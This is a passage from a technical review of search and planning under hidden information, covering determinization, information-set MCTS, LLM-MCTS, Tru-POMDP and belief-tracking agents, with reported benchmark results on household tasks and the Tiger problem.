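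Frank and Basin (1996), in *Search in Games with Incomplete Information*, showed that such sampling must lead to suboptimal play however many hidden states the program examines. They traced this to two errors. One, the two-door mistake, is strategy fusion, in which the program combines plans that differ from state to state, although the agent cannot tell the states apart and must follow one plan in all of them.

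The other error, non-locality, arises when another player knows more about the state than the searching agent does. If an opponent could have won immediately in one of the sampled states but didn't, that is evidence against that state. A program that solves each state separately ignores this evidence. The problem rarely arises for an agent that is the only customer in a shop, but it would in a negotiation.

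Strategy fusion does not always lead to a bad move. *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling in Game Tree Search* (Long, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2010) gives two conditions for it to do so. One part of the tree must contain choices whose results are opposite in different hidden states, and another part must offer something reliably better. The two-door problem meets both. If looking reduced the reward by 12, it would be worth −2, and determinization would correctly choose to wait, although it would still value waiting at 10 instead of 0.

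To find out how often this matters, Long and colleagues generated artificial games and compared determinization with optimal play. Determinization did worst when a player's last moves could still change the result, and did well when hidden information came out quickly. In the card games Skat and Hearts, the last choices rarely change the result and every trick reveals cards. They estimate that determinization loses only about 0.1 points per game to optimal play in these games, on a scale from −1 to 1. In a tiny form of poker, where no cards are revealed until the end, an opponent who knew the strategy of a program using determinization could win 0.17 bets per game from it when it played second, a position in which optimal play would win 0.06 bets per game.

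Losses were larger in other tests. *Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games* (Frank, Basin and Matsubara, 1998) tested Monte Carlo sampling on bridge problems from an expert textbook. Sampling solved 66% of them, while the paper's own algorithm solved over 95% and exposed five errors in the book. *Multiple Tree for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Auger, 2011) tested a determinizing player at phantom tic-tac-toe, in which neither side sees the other's marks. When two copies of it played each other, the first player won 56% of games and the second 28%, almost the same as when both sides moved at random. With near-optimal play on both sides, the figures were 85% and 4%.

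A web task is probably closer to the two-door example than to Skat. Skat players see more of the hidden cards as the game goes on, whichever cards they choose to play, but a web agent learns whether a jacket is in stock only if it clicks to check.

Strategy fusion can also occur in a search meant to plan over beliefs. If every simulated page is unique, each node below a page holds a single particle. A program that returns to such a node and continues from the stored state again plans with knowledge of where the prize is. Sunberg and Kochenderfer designed POMCPOW partly to prevent this, by collecting weighted particles at each node.

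The scores can cause the same problem. Zhou, Gao and Yu describe rewards that give a belief credit for success that no single plan could achieve. In their example, the agent could succeed from either of two states if it knew which one it was in, but it cannot tell them apart, and the action that one state requires leads to a dead end from the other. A language model that scores a page could make this mistake by reasoning that the prize is behind one of the doors and the agent can open that door.

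### Information-set search

*Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Cowling, Powley and Whitehouse, 2012) partly repaired determinization. Its method builds one tree whose nodes are information sets, which are groups of states that a player cannot tell apart. Each round samples a hidden state and follows only the branches possible in that state, but all rounds update the same averages. In the two-door problem, both possible states belong to the same node after the agent waits, so "open the left door" averages about 0 and the search prefers to look.

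With a single player, this method is very close to POMCP, as Cowling and colleagues point out. It also handles opponents, whose options may depend on cards the player cannot see. Its formula counts only the rounds in which a move was possible, instead of all visits to the parent node, so that a rarely available move does not get a huge exploration bonus whenever it turns up.

They compared the method with determinized UCT at 10,000 simulations per move each. In a Lord of the Rings board game with hidden pieces, the single tree was clearly stronger, partly because it put all its simulations into one tree and so looked further ahead. In a 4 × 4 phantom tic-tac-toe, the simplest version lost to determinization. That version assumed the player would see the opponent's hidden moves, which is another form of strategy fusion. A version with a separate tree for each player did better than determinization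 when time was short, but worse with more than about 1.5 seconds per move.

In the Chinese card game Dou Di Zhu, information-set search and determinization performed about equally, winning 42.3% and 43.6% of games. The large number of possible actions limited information-set search. An opponent with a given hand has about 88 possible opening plays, but 1,000 sampled hands allow about 1,500 different plays in total. The shared tree needs a branch for each, so the search spent its simulations trying new moves near the root and hardly looked ahead. Sampling possible shops could cause the same problem, since each possible results page would offer different jackets to click.

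The method also treats every state in an information set as equally likely. Cowling and colleagues defend this for their games, where they think players seldom learn much from an opponent's moves. In other problems, it discards the most useful information in the history. Suppose earlier clues make it 97% likely that the prize is on the left, and looking has a reward of −12. Opening the left door has an expected reward of 9.4, but a search that weights both doors equally values each at 0 and may open either. The method also assumes that opponents can see the player's own hidden cards, and it does not solve non-locality. Cowling and colleagues gave no proof that it converges to optimal play.

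For comparison, programs that could see the hidden state also played the phantom game, and they lost none of 37,880 games. MC-DML has a similar advantage when it simulates from a saved copy of Zork I, so its scores don't show how well it would plan if it had to guess what lay below the trapdoor.

### What a text history leaves out

An agent that stores its instruction, actions and pages at each node has the right kind of tree, since POMCP's nodes are also histories. But the stored text doesn't provide a way to sample the next page with the right probabilities. In Silver and Veness's proof, the probability of an observation after a history is an average over the hidden states, weighted by the belief. If a language model could generate next pages from the history with exactly those probabilities, plain UCT over histories would converge to the best plan without an explicit hidden state.

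Some games allow such a history-based simulator. Cowling and colleagues describe a program for Klondike solitaire that decides what a face-down card is only when the player turns it over. The program won about 35% of its games, more than double the estimated human rate. This method works when the hidden fact has no effect until the player uncovers it. Silver and Veness warn that history-based simulators are usually slower and harder to write than simulators that work from a full state.

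If the belief gives the jacket a one-third chance of being in stock, the model would have to write "sold out" on the product page in two thirds of the simulations. It would also have to stay consistent within each simulation, so that a jacket sold out on its product page isn't available in the basket. A model that always writes the most likely page would write "sold out" every time, even if its beliefs are right. Sampling a state at the start of each simulation keeps the pages consistent because it fixes whether the jacket is in stock.

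A planner also has to work out what a new page implies about the hidden state. The history records that the agent saw a "selling fast" badge, but updating the belief also requires knowing how often the shop puts that badge on jackets it still has in M and on jackets it has sold out of. The planner needs a starting belief as well. Auger left open how to compute a belief from the middle of a game without working forward from the beginning, and a shopping agent always faces this problem because it arrives after the shop has been selling jackets for months.

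A written summary may lose part of the belief even when every statement in it is correct. Solinas and colleagues give the example of two cells that may each hold an object. In one belief, exactly one cell holds an object. In the other, either both do or neither does. The summary "each cell has a 50% chance of holding an object" is correct for both beliefs, but an action that succeeds only when both cells are full will always fail under the first belief and succeed half the time under the second.

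A language model can write some of the missing parts as a program. In *PIANIST* (Light, Xing and colleagues, 2024), a model reads a game's description and writes code for its hidden states, its transitions and the states that each player cannot tell apart. The search then averages its values over those indistinguishable states, as information-set search does. In Goofspiel, a card game of simultaneous bids, this planner won about half of its six-card games against a planner that used the true rules. It won two thirds of 30 games against a language model that chose its cards directly.

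Unlike a game, a shop publishes no rules for its stock, so the planner has to rely on general knowledge of what is usually true. Language models have a lot of this knowledge. LLM-MCTS runs a POMCP-style search whose starting belief comes from a language model, and the later Tru-POMDP has the model list the possible hidden states.

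## What did LLM-MCTS show?

LLM-MCTS is a planner for a simulated household robot that cannot see into closed cupboards or other rooms. Zhao, Lee and Hsu (2023), in *Large Language Models as Commonsense Knowledge for Large-Scale Task Planning*, used GPT-3.5 in a POMCP-style search to guess where objects are and suggest what to do next. They tested the planner in VirtualHome, a simulator of furnished apartments, on instructions such as "put one apple inside the fridge". The robot can walk to things, open and close them, pick up one object at a time and put it down. There are far too many possible actions to try them all, and the apple could be in any of about 20 places.

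### Building the belief

The program starts with a list of the 85 kinds of movable object, about 20 containers and surfaces, and four rooms that an apartment can contain. For each kind of object, it prompts GPT-3.5 several times for likely positions and counts how often each place comes up. The prompt includes a few examples, such as soap on the bathroom counter.

Suppose GPT-3.5 places the apple in the fridge eight times, on the kitchen table six times, on the kitchen counter four times and on the coffee table twice. Those places get probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Every place it never chose gets 0.001, so that a wrong guess cannot permanently rule out the true position.

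When the robot sees the apple, that place gets probability 1 and all the others get 0. When it looks somewhere and finds no apple, that place gets 0 and the program rescales the rest. After the robot finds no apple on the kitchen table or counter, the fridge's probability rises from about 40% to about 78%. The program stores this belief as a table of probabilities rather than a set of particles, so it can't run out of particles as POMCP can.

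### Choosing an action

Like POMCP, LLM-MCTS samples a hidden state (here, a location for every object) in each simulation and walks down a tree of histories, but it chooses actions with PUCT.

The priors come from a second prompt, which contains the goal, the actions completed so far, the visible objects and the kinds of action allowed. GPT-3.5 writes the remaining steps of a plan, and the program samples several such answers. Because "get the apple" may not match any command the simulator accepts, the program compares the suggestions with the admissible actions through embeddings, numerical vectors that lie close together for sentences with similar meanings. It then mixes the resulting probabilities with a uniform distribution:

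P(a | h) = λ / |A| + (1 − λ) · P_LLM(a | h)

Here *h* is the history, |A| is the number of admissible actions, and λ sets the weight of the uniform part. The uniform part gives a small prior to admissible actions that GPT-3.5 never suggests, so the search can eventually reach them.

Hand-written rules determine what each simulated action does. When the simulated robot opens the fridge, it sees an apple if the sampled state has one there. Rollouts take random actions and earn a reward if the simulated apartment ends up satisfying the goal. After each real action, the program updates its belief and searches again.

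The example settings on the project's code page are 100 simulations, a depth of 20 steps, an exploration constant of 24 and a discount of 0.95 per step. With that discount, a goal reached after 20 steps counts about 36% as much as one reached immediately, which favours short plans.

Zhao and colleagues call GPT-3.5 a world model when it guesses the initial locations of objects. This use of the term is broader than in most of the planning literature, since GPT-3.5 never predicts the result of an action.

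### 800 household tasks

Each of the 800 test tasks required the robot to move one, two or three objects to given places. Some tasks used apartments and object-place combinations from the training examples, and others used new ones. The robot succeeded if it finished within 30 actions. For comparison, Zhao and colleagues ran plain UCT, GPT-3.5 choosing actions by itself, and a small GPT-2 model trained on demonstrations by an expert program that could see everything.

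Plain UCT scored 0% in every category, and a rough calculation shows why. Putting an apple in the fridge takes about six actions: walk to the kitchen, walk to the apple, grab it, walk to the fridge, open it, and put the apple in. If the robot has 40 possible actions at each step, at most about one in 100,000 random 20-step runs contains those six in the right order. A search with 100 simulations will almost never reach a reward, and without one, its choices are no better than random.

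On three-part tasks in familiar apartments, GPT-3.5 alone succeeded 5.4% of the time, and LLM-MCTS succeeded 33.6% of the time. If the parts were independent and equally hard, each part would be completed about 38% of the time without the search and 70% with it. The step limit leaves little room for detours, since one successful three-part run that Zhao and colleagues print took 20 actions, one of which failed.

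### What the ablations isolate

Zhao and colleagues take these results to show that a language model contains both a usable model of the world and a usable policy, and that a search using both does better than either alone. They tested this by changing one part of LLM-MCTS at a time.

Without GPT-3.5's action prior, the score fell to 0% everywhere, so the search needed the prior at this number of simulations. The zeros don't show how good the belief was, because a search that never finds a reward scores 0% whether the belief is good or bad. In their conference slides, Lee and colleagues describe the UCT baseline as the language model's world model without its policy. That is nearly the same set-up, so the two rows of zeros amount to roughly one finding.

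In *Scalable Task Planning via Large Language Models and Structured World Representations*, Pérez-Dattari, Li and colleagues (2024) tested plain MCTS in VirtualHome apartments with about 280 objects. It solved no tasks, even though the planner knew where everything was. They then used GPT-4o to shorten the list of objects once, before planning. GPT-4o picked relevant categories from a hierarchy, then individual objects, and then anything else the plan would have to involve, such as the box that holds the banana. This left an average of 8.5 objects for one-part tasks and 10 for two-part tasks. With the shorter list, the same search solved all the one-part tasks, 70% of two-part tasks and 45% of three-part tasks. So the number of objects was enough to make plain search fail even with nothing hidden, and pruning the list once did much of what LLM-MCTS does with a prior at every node.

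GPT-4o did even better when it chose actions from the shortened list without the search. It solved all the two-part tasks, 85% of the three-part tasks and 73% of the five-part tasks, while the search solved none of the five-part tasks. These figures exclude the 10 to 20% of tasks in which the pruning failed. The search had no policy prior in this test, so the result doesn't contradict Zhao and colleagues, but it raises the question of how much search adds to a model stronger than GPT-3.5.

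In the second ablation, Zhao and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5's guesses about object positions with a uniform distribution, and the search scored at most 3.2% in any category. GPT-3.5 without any search had scored 5.4% on three-part tasks, so searching with a bad belief was worse than not searching. The robot's ignorance alone can't explain such a low score. Walking to a container and opening it takes two actions, so even a robot that checked places in random order could look into about ten of them and still have time to move one object. The problem is probably the simulations. Each one puts the apple in a different place, so any one action leads to a reward in few of them, and 100 simulations are not enough to show which action is best.

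This is good evidence that the belief matters, but the test also suited GPT-3.5's guesses unusually well. According to the paper's appendix, VirtualHome places objects using a predefined commonsense distribution, in familiar and new apartments alike, so apples were mostly where one would expect. The results don't show how well the method would work in a home whose owner keeps the remote control in a kitchen cabinet, and there may be no commonsense knowledge about what a particular online shop stocks.

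The third ablation let the program see every object from the start. The program then did only slightly better than the full method, so GPT-3.5's guesses were nearly as useful as the truth, and most of the remaining failures had other causes. These tasks are therefore a weak test of planning under uncertainty, because a better strategy for gathering information could hardly help more than seeing everything did.

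The experiments did not control for computing time. LLM-MCTS took about 68 seconds per decision and GPT-3.5 alone took 1.2, so a 30-step task could take 34 minutes instead of 36 seconds. None of the baselines let GPT-3.5 use that extra time in a simpler way, such as writing many plans and picking the most common first step, or reading the list of likely positions in its prompt. Some of the gain over GPT-3.5 alone may come from querying it many more times rather than from the tree search.

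### Failures

Zhao and colleagues sorted the failures into three kinds, which often overlapped. Policy errors were the most common. GPT-3.5 sometimes kept opening and closing the microwave, and it often suggested actions that were impossible at that moment.

In one failed run, a bad suggestion combined with a translation error. The task was to put a fork on the coffee table. GPT-3.5 proposed walking to the fork, but no fork was in sight. The embedding comparison replaced this with the most similar admissible action, walking to a knife, which is very close in wording and meaning but doesn't help with the task. The robot walked to the knife again and again. Similarly, if GPT-3.5 suggested opening the fridge while the robot was too far away, the program substituted some other action instead of first walking to the fridge.

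The third kind of failure was a wrong belief. In another failed run, GPT-3.5 predicted that the apple was on the coffee table or the nightstand, so the robot visited the living room and the bedroom, using four actions before it reached the kitchen. Zhao and colleagues partly blame the random rollouts, which can give a wrong position a higher estimated value than the right one. This is plausible because a random run is more likely to pick up an apple lying in the open than one behind a fridge door. The 0.001 floor helps only slowly in such cases. If the apple is on a sofa that no answer named, there is only about a 10% chance that any of 100 simulations will put it there. The robot has to rule out the more likely places first, which uses up its 30 actions.

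Shi and colleagues think the fixed prior suits LLM-MCTS to household rearrangement, where common sense helps a lot, but makes it less effective in text games.

### What the method takes for granted

The simulator's actions are deterministic, and the program has the rules for them. The program also needs a complete list of objects and places before it starts. The later planner in *Tru-POMDP* (2025) does not need this list.

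The jacket shop has neither. The household robot can also check a guess safely and with little effort by opening a door, and closing it restores the earlier state.

Another weakness of LLM-MCTS is how often it calls the language model. Each new node needs its own set of sampled suggestions, so 100 simulations can require about 100 rounds of queries before the robot moves once. To avoid so many calls, the robot planner in *Prime the search* (2025) queries the model only at the initial state instead of in every simulation.

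### Policy or world model?

Zhao and colleagues also asked when a language model's knowledge is better used as a policy, by asking it what to do, and when as a model of the world, by asking it for facts and letting an algorithm work out the action. They answered with the minimum description length principle, which prefers the shorter of two explanations that fit the data equally well. One version of it is a theorem in learning theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule *h* that takes |h| bits to write down satisfies

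true error ≤ training error + √( (|h| + ln(2/δ)) / 2m )

where *m* is the number of independent training examples. For the same number of examples and the same training error, a shorter rule has a tighter guarantee.

Multiplication is the simplest illustration. Treating it as a policy, which maps each question to its answer, requires a table with 81 million entries just for pairs of four-digit numbers. Long multiplication requires only a 100-entry table of single-digit products and a short procedure.

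Zhao and colleagues' test on air travel follows the same pattern. A policy gives the next city to fly to for each pair of current city and destination. For a traveller going from Singapore to New Orleans, that might be San Francisco. With 100 cities, the policy needs 9,900 entries. A world model lists only the direct flights, which makes 1,000 entries if each city has about ten, and an ordinary search algorithm can then find the route. To get the same guarantee from the theorem, the policy would need about ten times as many examples. When Zhao and colleagues tried both methods with a language model, having it list flights and then searching over them worked better than asking it for the next city directly.

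The paper also applies the argument to household tasks. With 85 objects and 20 places, there are 1,700 possible one-part goals and about 4.9 billion combinations of three. The world model needs only about 105 facts, which give the location of each object and the room each container or surface is in. By this count, the world model should generalise to new combinations far better than a memorised plan for each goal.

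The count assumes the policy is a plain lookup table. A policy that handles one object at a time needs only the 1,700 entries, however many parts the task has. In air travel, "fly to the nearest big hub" is a very short policy that is often good enough. Nobody knows how a language model encodes flights or kitchens, so the length of a table that a person would write may be a poor measure of what the model has learned. The theorem also assumes that training examples are independent and drawn from the same distribution as the test, and a language model's training text meets neither condition. Zhao and colleagues offer the principle as a guide, concluding that a world model is likely to work better when its description is substantially shorter than the policy's. Their own planner uses both, because even an inaccurate policy can help the search choose where to look first.

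Theory supports the idea for some problems. In *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, Feng and Zhong (2023) constructed decision problems around logic puzzles in which the rules are simple to represent, but choosing the best action is NP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. They also constructed problems in which the rules and the best policy are both simple and only the value function is hard to represent. So a simple world model doesn't always come with a complicated policy; it depends on the task. In their examples, the value function is always among the hardest things to represent, which is a reason for caution about planners that ask a language model how promising a state is.

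*On the Empirical Complexity of Reasoning and Planning in LLMs* (Kang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study by four researchers, three of whom had worked on LLM-MCTS, compared reasoning in a single line of steps with reasoning that branches into a tree. It covered six tasks, including school arithmetic, air travel and block stacking. Both approaches benefited greatly from splitting a task into steps that each take few examples to learn. The tree had an advantage over the single line on computationally hard problems. This is a narrower case for tree search than the household results might suggest, since moving three objects one after another takes many steps but is not computationally hard.

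### Stronger models and other planners

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and a re-run with GPT-4o gave mixed results. *Doubly Robust Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Liu and Beam, 2025) followed Zhao and colleagues in using a language model as both world model and policy in VirtualHome, and also tested a different way of estimating values. The ordinary average includes many results from poor actions that the search tried only to explore. The new estimator starts from a predicted value and corrects it wherever a simulation turned out better or worse than predicted, giving more weight to simulations whose actions a better policy would also have chosen. Liu and Beam then blend this estimate with the ordinary average.

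| Language model and task | Ordinary average | Blended estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, new one-part tasks | 32.4% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4o, new one-part tasks | 85.4% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o, unfamiliar objects | 23.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4o, new combinations | 19.0% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4o, new combinations and unfamiliar objects | 10.3% | 20.7% |

On the one-part tasks, the choice of language model mattered most. Switching from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4o added 53 points to the ordinary search, while the better estimate added 18 points with the small model and 6 with the large one. On the hardest tasks, the estimate doubled the success rate, but the percentages correspond to 3 and 6 successes out of 29, so the difference could be due to chance. Liu and Beam also tried several blending weights and kept the one that performed best, which may make the new method look better than it is.

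The low scores on combined tasks don't mean that GPT-4o is worse at them than GPT-3.5 was, because Liu and Beam allowed only 10 steps, and the two successful two-part runs in Zhao and colleagues' appendix took 11 and 12. The drop on unfamiliar objects is harder to explain. "Unfamiliar" means only that the object, such as a blender, did not appear in the training examples, and GPT-4o can surely predict where people keep blenders. If the method's success came mostly from the model's common sense, the score should not fall from 85.4% to 23.5%. Liu and Beam did not run GPT-4o without search, so their results can't show whether the large gain from search that Zhao and colleagues found with GPT-3.5 persists with a better model.

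The idea of taking the starting belief from a language model has lasted better than LLM-MCTS's search method. In *Large-Language-Model-Guided State Estimation for Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning*, Kim, Arora and colleagues (2026) use GPT-4o to guess where objects are, but their robot doesn't plan with MCTS. They present the possible rooms as a multiple-choice question and read the probabilities of the answer letters instead of sampling repeatedly. Their planner then gives the robot a larger penalty for looking in less likely places, such as 2 for a place with a 50% chance of holding the object and 20 for one with a 5% chance.

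Kim and colleagues also correct a simplification in LLM-MCTS's belief. LLM-MCTS keeps a separate distribution for each object, so finding the fork doesn't change the estimate of where the knife is. Kim and colleagues use embeddings to estimate how similar two objects are, and finding one object then shifts the belief about the other in proportion to their similarity. For example, if the knife is equally likely to be in any of four rooms and its similarity to the fork is 0.6, finding the fork in the kitchen raises the probability that the knife is there from 25% to 70%. A language model first checks whether the rule makes sense for the object, because finding a light switch in the bedroom doesn't mean that all the switches are there.

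The other simplification is that a place's probability drops to zero as soon as the robot looks there and doesn't see the object. Kim and colleagues account for how much of the place the robot could see. If the cup has a 50% chance of being in the kitchen, and the robot sees half the kitchen's surfaces without finding it, the probability falls to about a third.

The researchers took object positions from Housekeep, a large existing dataset of household arrangements, to avoid choosing positions that favoured their own method. The full system cut planning and execution time by 62.7% in simulation and 72.6% on a real robot, compared with a version that used neither location guesses nor similarity. It also still performed well in homes they had arranged to make the commonsense guesses misleading, which the 2023 test did not include.

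## Does tracking beliefs explicitly work better?

LLM-MCTS stored its belief as a table of probabilities. Most language-model agents store only their history as text, so the model has to work out what is likely each time it chooses an action. In the jacket shop, such an agent would have the words "selling fast" somewhere in its prompt, while an agent with an explicit belief would have stored a one-third probability that the $55 jacket is in stock in size M.

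The text contains at least as much information as the number, because anyone who knows how the shop works can calculate the number from the text, but a language model may not do so reliably. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, point out that different histories can justify the same belief. If a sensor reports "left, right, left", the evidence is the same as if it had reported "left, left, right", so a consistent agent would act the same way. But a language model receives a different prompt in each case and may choose differently.

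### Beliefs written as text

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) found that a leading cause of failure on ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator, is that agents ignore what they have observed. For example, an agent searching for a knife sees one on the table, writes that it still needs to find a knife, and keeps searching.

To find out why it happens, they collected 100 such cases from two agents, one trained on demonstrations and one by reinforcement learning. They asked each model a yes-or-no question about the fact it had ignored, such as whether the key was in the box, and measured the difference between the scores it gave to "yes" and "no" as its next word. They then subtracted the same difference for a prompt without any history, to cancel out any general tendency to answer "yes".

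Before the action that revealed the fact, the models leaned neither way. After the action, but before its result appeared, they leaned strongly towards the wrong answer. The result then stated the right answer, and they still leaned towards the wrong one, only a little less. Wang and colleagues call this belief inertia. When they added a correct description of the situation to the prompt, the models' answers became right and the agents completed more of the tasks, so the agents could reason well enough once they had the facts. (These were all cases in which an agent had already ignored something, so the probe explains those failures but doesn't show how often a model updates correctly.)

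One method has the model write down what it expected its last action to do, compare that with what happened, and then rewrite a short summary of the situation, which replaces the full history. With DeepSeek V3.2 and no training, this raised success rates by an average of 3.28 points across three benchmarks. The gain over ReAct, a common design in which a model alternates written reasoning with actions, was between 0.7 and 3.1 points. Training models of 1.7 and 3 billion parameters to follow the same steps gave an average gain of 10.37 points. The shorter prompts also cut the 3-billion-parameter model's token use from about 1,213 to 893 per task.

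More reasoning alone does not seem to explain the gain. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek succeeded 46.3% of the time when asked to reflect several times and 49.8% of the time with the three steps, even though the repeated reflection used more reasoning tokens. But in Wang and colleagues' formulas, the new observation is already in the prompt when the model writes its expectation, so the model can adjust the expectation to fit. Having the model write its expectation before it sees the observation would be a better test of their explanation.

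In *PABU*, Jiang, Ge and colleagues (2026) discard even more of the history. Their agent keeps the instruction, a phrase describing the current stage of the task, the actions it has already tried during that stage, the actions now available, and a few observations the model has chosen to save. They fine-tuned a model on successful runs labelled with this information. It completed 81.0% of tasks across the eight environments of the AgentGym benchmark, a 23.9% improvement over the best earlier model that used full histories, and needed 9.5 steps on average instead of 13.0. They also replaced unhelpful actions in the training runs with the next useful one, so some of the improvement may come from better examples rather than the shorter record.

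Jiang and colleagues state that their belief is not a probability estimate over hidden states. The summary in Wang and colleagues' method is not one either. A text belief can record that the jacket has a "selling fast" badge, and that may be enough for a model choosing one action at a time, but a tree search needs probabilities to sample from.

### Tru-POMDP

*Tru-POMDP* describes a kitchen robot that gets vague instructions such as "prepare the kitchen for a party". Unlike LLM-MCTS, its planner has to guess which objects the person wants and where they should go, as well as where they are now. It makes these guesses with a three-level tree.

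At the first level, the language model proposes several sets of objects that might satisfy the instruction and gives each set a confidence score. At the second, it chooses a destination for every object in each set. At the third, it lists and scores likely locations for each of those objects that the robot can't see. Each path through the tree becomes one particle, a complete guess about the goal and the kitchen. The particle's weight is the product of the scores along the path, scaled so that the weights add up to 1.

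Suppose the model proposes two sets for the party, and that the crisps are already in view:

| Wanted objects | Destination | Guess about what is hidden | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine glass and crisps (0.6) | Counter | Glass in the dishwasher (0.7) | 0.42 |
| Wine glass and crisps (0.6) | Counter | Glass in the cabinet (0.3) | 0.18 |
| Cake (0.4) | Table | Cake in the fridge (0.9) | 0.36 |
| Cake (0.4) | Table | Cake in the oven (0.1) | 0.04 |

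After each action, the program applies that action to every particle and deletes the particles that don't match what the robot now sees. If the robot opens the dishwasher and finds no glass, the program deletes the first particle, and the rest have a total weight of 0.58. That is above the paper's example threshold of 0.3, so the program keeps them without calling the model. If their total weight had been only 0.2, the program would have prompted the model with the full history for new guesses and assigned those guesses the other 0.8.

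This differs from the ordinary Bayesian update, which would rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1. In effect, the rule treats the lost weight as the probability that the true state was never on the list. That suits a kitchen where the model may not have thought of the right object, but it can also underrate a correct guess. If the true state starts with a weight of 0.2 and the robot rules out everything else, the Bayesian update raises its weight to 1, while this rule leaves it at 0.2 unless the model proposes it again.

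The particles also determine the list of actions. The robot can open any closed place, pick up any visible object that some particle lists as wanted, or put what it is holding in any open place. An object that appears in no particle adds no actions, so the list stays short even though a kitchen could contain any number of objects.

The planner then searches with DESPOT. Before any task begins, the language model writes the rollout policy once, as a C++ function, from a general description of moving objects around a kitchen. The search can therefore run many simulations without calling the model.

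The function takes the full simulated state as input, including the goal and where the hidden objects are. If a scenario puts the glass in the dishwasher, the simulated robot can go straight there. This is the strategy fusion mistake again, but only at the leaves of the tree, and it may make the values too high for branches where the robot would still have to search.

### The kitchen tests

The experiments used 300 generated tasks in five simulated kitchens with up to 40 places, as many as 29 of which were closed at the start. Each task involved two to eight wanted objects. The robot had 25 to 35 steps and ten minutes of planning time, and every method used GPT-4.1.

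On tasks with three or more unknown objects, ReAct and its variant Reflexion, which reviews its mistakes after repeated failures, succeeded less than 20% of the time. Describing the objects, actions and goal structure in their prompts raised this to around 40%. *Tru-POMDP* reports that its own planner succeeded more often than any of these and used the fewest tokens. LLM-MCTS exceeded the ten-minute limit on every task because it calls the language model throughout the search, so its success rate of zero reflects its speed and is weak evidence about the quality of its beliefs.

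Removing parts of the planner gave more useful evidence about beliefs. Replacing the set of particles with the single most likely guess reduced performance substantially, because the planner could not recover when that guess was wrong. Asking GPT-4.1 for all the particles in one query, without the three levels, reduced it even more. Several hypotheses therefore help only if they are good. Generating a new belief at every step, instead of filtering the old one, hurt performance on the hardest tasks and took up to three times as long.

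A version without the search had the lowest success rates and rewards. It gave GPT-4.1 the weighted particles and asked for the next action. The belief was as good as the full planner's, but GPT-4.1 did not use it to make good decisions.

The tests gave the robot more feedback than it might get in practice. The prompt for new guesses lists the wrong arrangements the robot has tried and the objects already in the right place. A person who asked for a party kitchen might not comment on every object the robot puts down.

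### The Belief-State Engine

Chattopadhayay and Halder use the division of labour that did worst in the kitchens. Their Belief-State Engine, a small program outside the language model, applies Bayes' theorem after each observation and gives the model a table of the hidden states with their probabilities to four decimal places. The model then chooses the action without seeing the history.

They prove that this combination is a valid policy for the MDP whose states are beliefs. Two histories that lead to the same belief produce the same prompt, so differences in how the histories are worded can't affect the choice. The proof doesn't show that the model chooses well. They explain that the whole agent's value equals the value of the model's choices when it has the correct belief.

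The tests used GPT-4o on the Tiger problem, a standard small POMDP. A tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 points and opening the tiger's door loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and correctly indicates the tiger's side 85% of the time. In the tests, the agent could act on one sound from the start.

After one sound, opening the door that seems safe has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so the agent should listen again. If the second sound matches the first, the probability that this door is safe rises to about 97% and the expected reward to about 6.7.

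| Over 40 episodes | Latest observation only | Belief in the model's own words | Exact probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the safe door | 32 | 32 | 38 |
| Average discounted return | −12.00 | −12.00 | 3.06 |
| Extra times listened | 0 | 0 | 1.45 |
| Tokens per episode | 459 | 249 | 1,270 |

Both other agents opened a door immediately in every episode. GPT-4o was more cautious when it saw the belief as a number, "0.85", but not when it wrote a belief in words. The difference in success is six episodes, though, and when Chattopadhayay and Halder reran the same engine for their ablations, it succeeded in 21 of 25 episodes (84%), close to the other agents' 80%.

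They also planned to compare the engine with chain-of-thought prompting, ReAct, POMCP, and QMDP, a planner that assumes the hidden state will become visible after the next action. They ran none of these comparisons because the model calls would have exceeded their budget. So no agent in the test had its full history as text, and the results can't show whether exact probabilities work better than a model that can reread all the evidence. The results also don't show how the engine compares with an ordinary POMDP planner, which could solve a problem this small without a language model.

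Short-sighted planning can also work in Tiger. As described, the engine's instructions are for the model to pick the action with the highest expected immediate reward. At 85%, listening has an immediate reward of −1 and opening the better door −6.5, so this rule gives the right answer. In the earlier two-door problem, where waiting has a reward of 0 and looking has a reward of −1, an agent following the same rule would wait forever, however accurate its belief. This may be partly why the kitchen planner needed its search.

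The results were less clear on a larger problem, in which the agent attacks a simulated network of six machines that may or may not be vulnerable. The average return was −2.8 with exact probabilities, 7.9 with a belief stated in words and −5.4 with only the latest observation, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped too much for any of the three to be clearly best.

### What a belief has to preserve

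A list of 64 probabilities fits easily in a prompt, but the 20-rock version of RockSample has about a million hidden states, so a planner has to compress its belief. The choice of what to keep can matter more than the search. The best evidence on this comes from BETS, a planner by Solinas and colleagues that doesn't use a language model.

BetaZero, like BETS, learns from experience, but it reduces its particles to the mean and standard deviation of each variable. In a medium-sized PocMan maze, BETS scored 78.1 and BetaZero 40.9. If a ghost may be in either of two corridors, its average position is somewhere between them, where the ghost isn't. BETS's learned summary can represent both corridors, as well as links between the ghosts' positions. In a separate test, this summary predicted future rewards better than the means and variances of 8,192 particles did.

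With this summary, BETS did almost as well without the search. Its policy network, choosing actions directly, scored 72.4 in the same maze and 13.9 on the 20-rock problem, where the full search scored 15.0 and the best competing planner 11.3. In LightDark, where only the agent's position on a line is hidden, the simple summary was enough for BetaZero to match BETS on the easier version and beat it on the harder one, by 14.4 to 13.0.

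BETS complicates the choice between text and probabilities because its belief is a list of numbers that a person couldn't read but the planner can sample hidden states from. A language model might form an equally useful internal representation when it reads a history, but ordinary text training includes nothing like the true hidden states that BETS learned from.

### Where do the probabilities come from?

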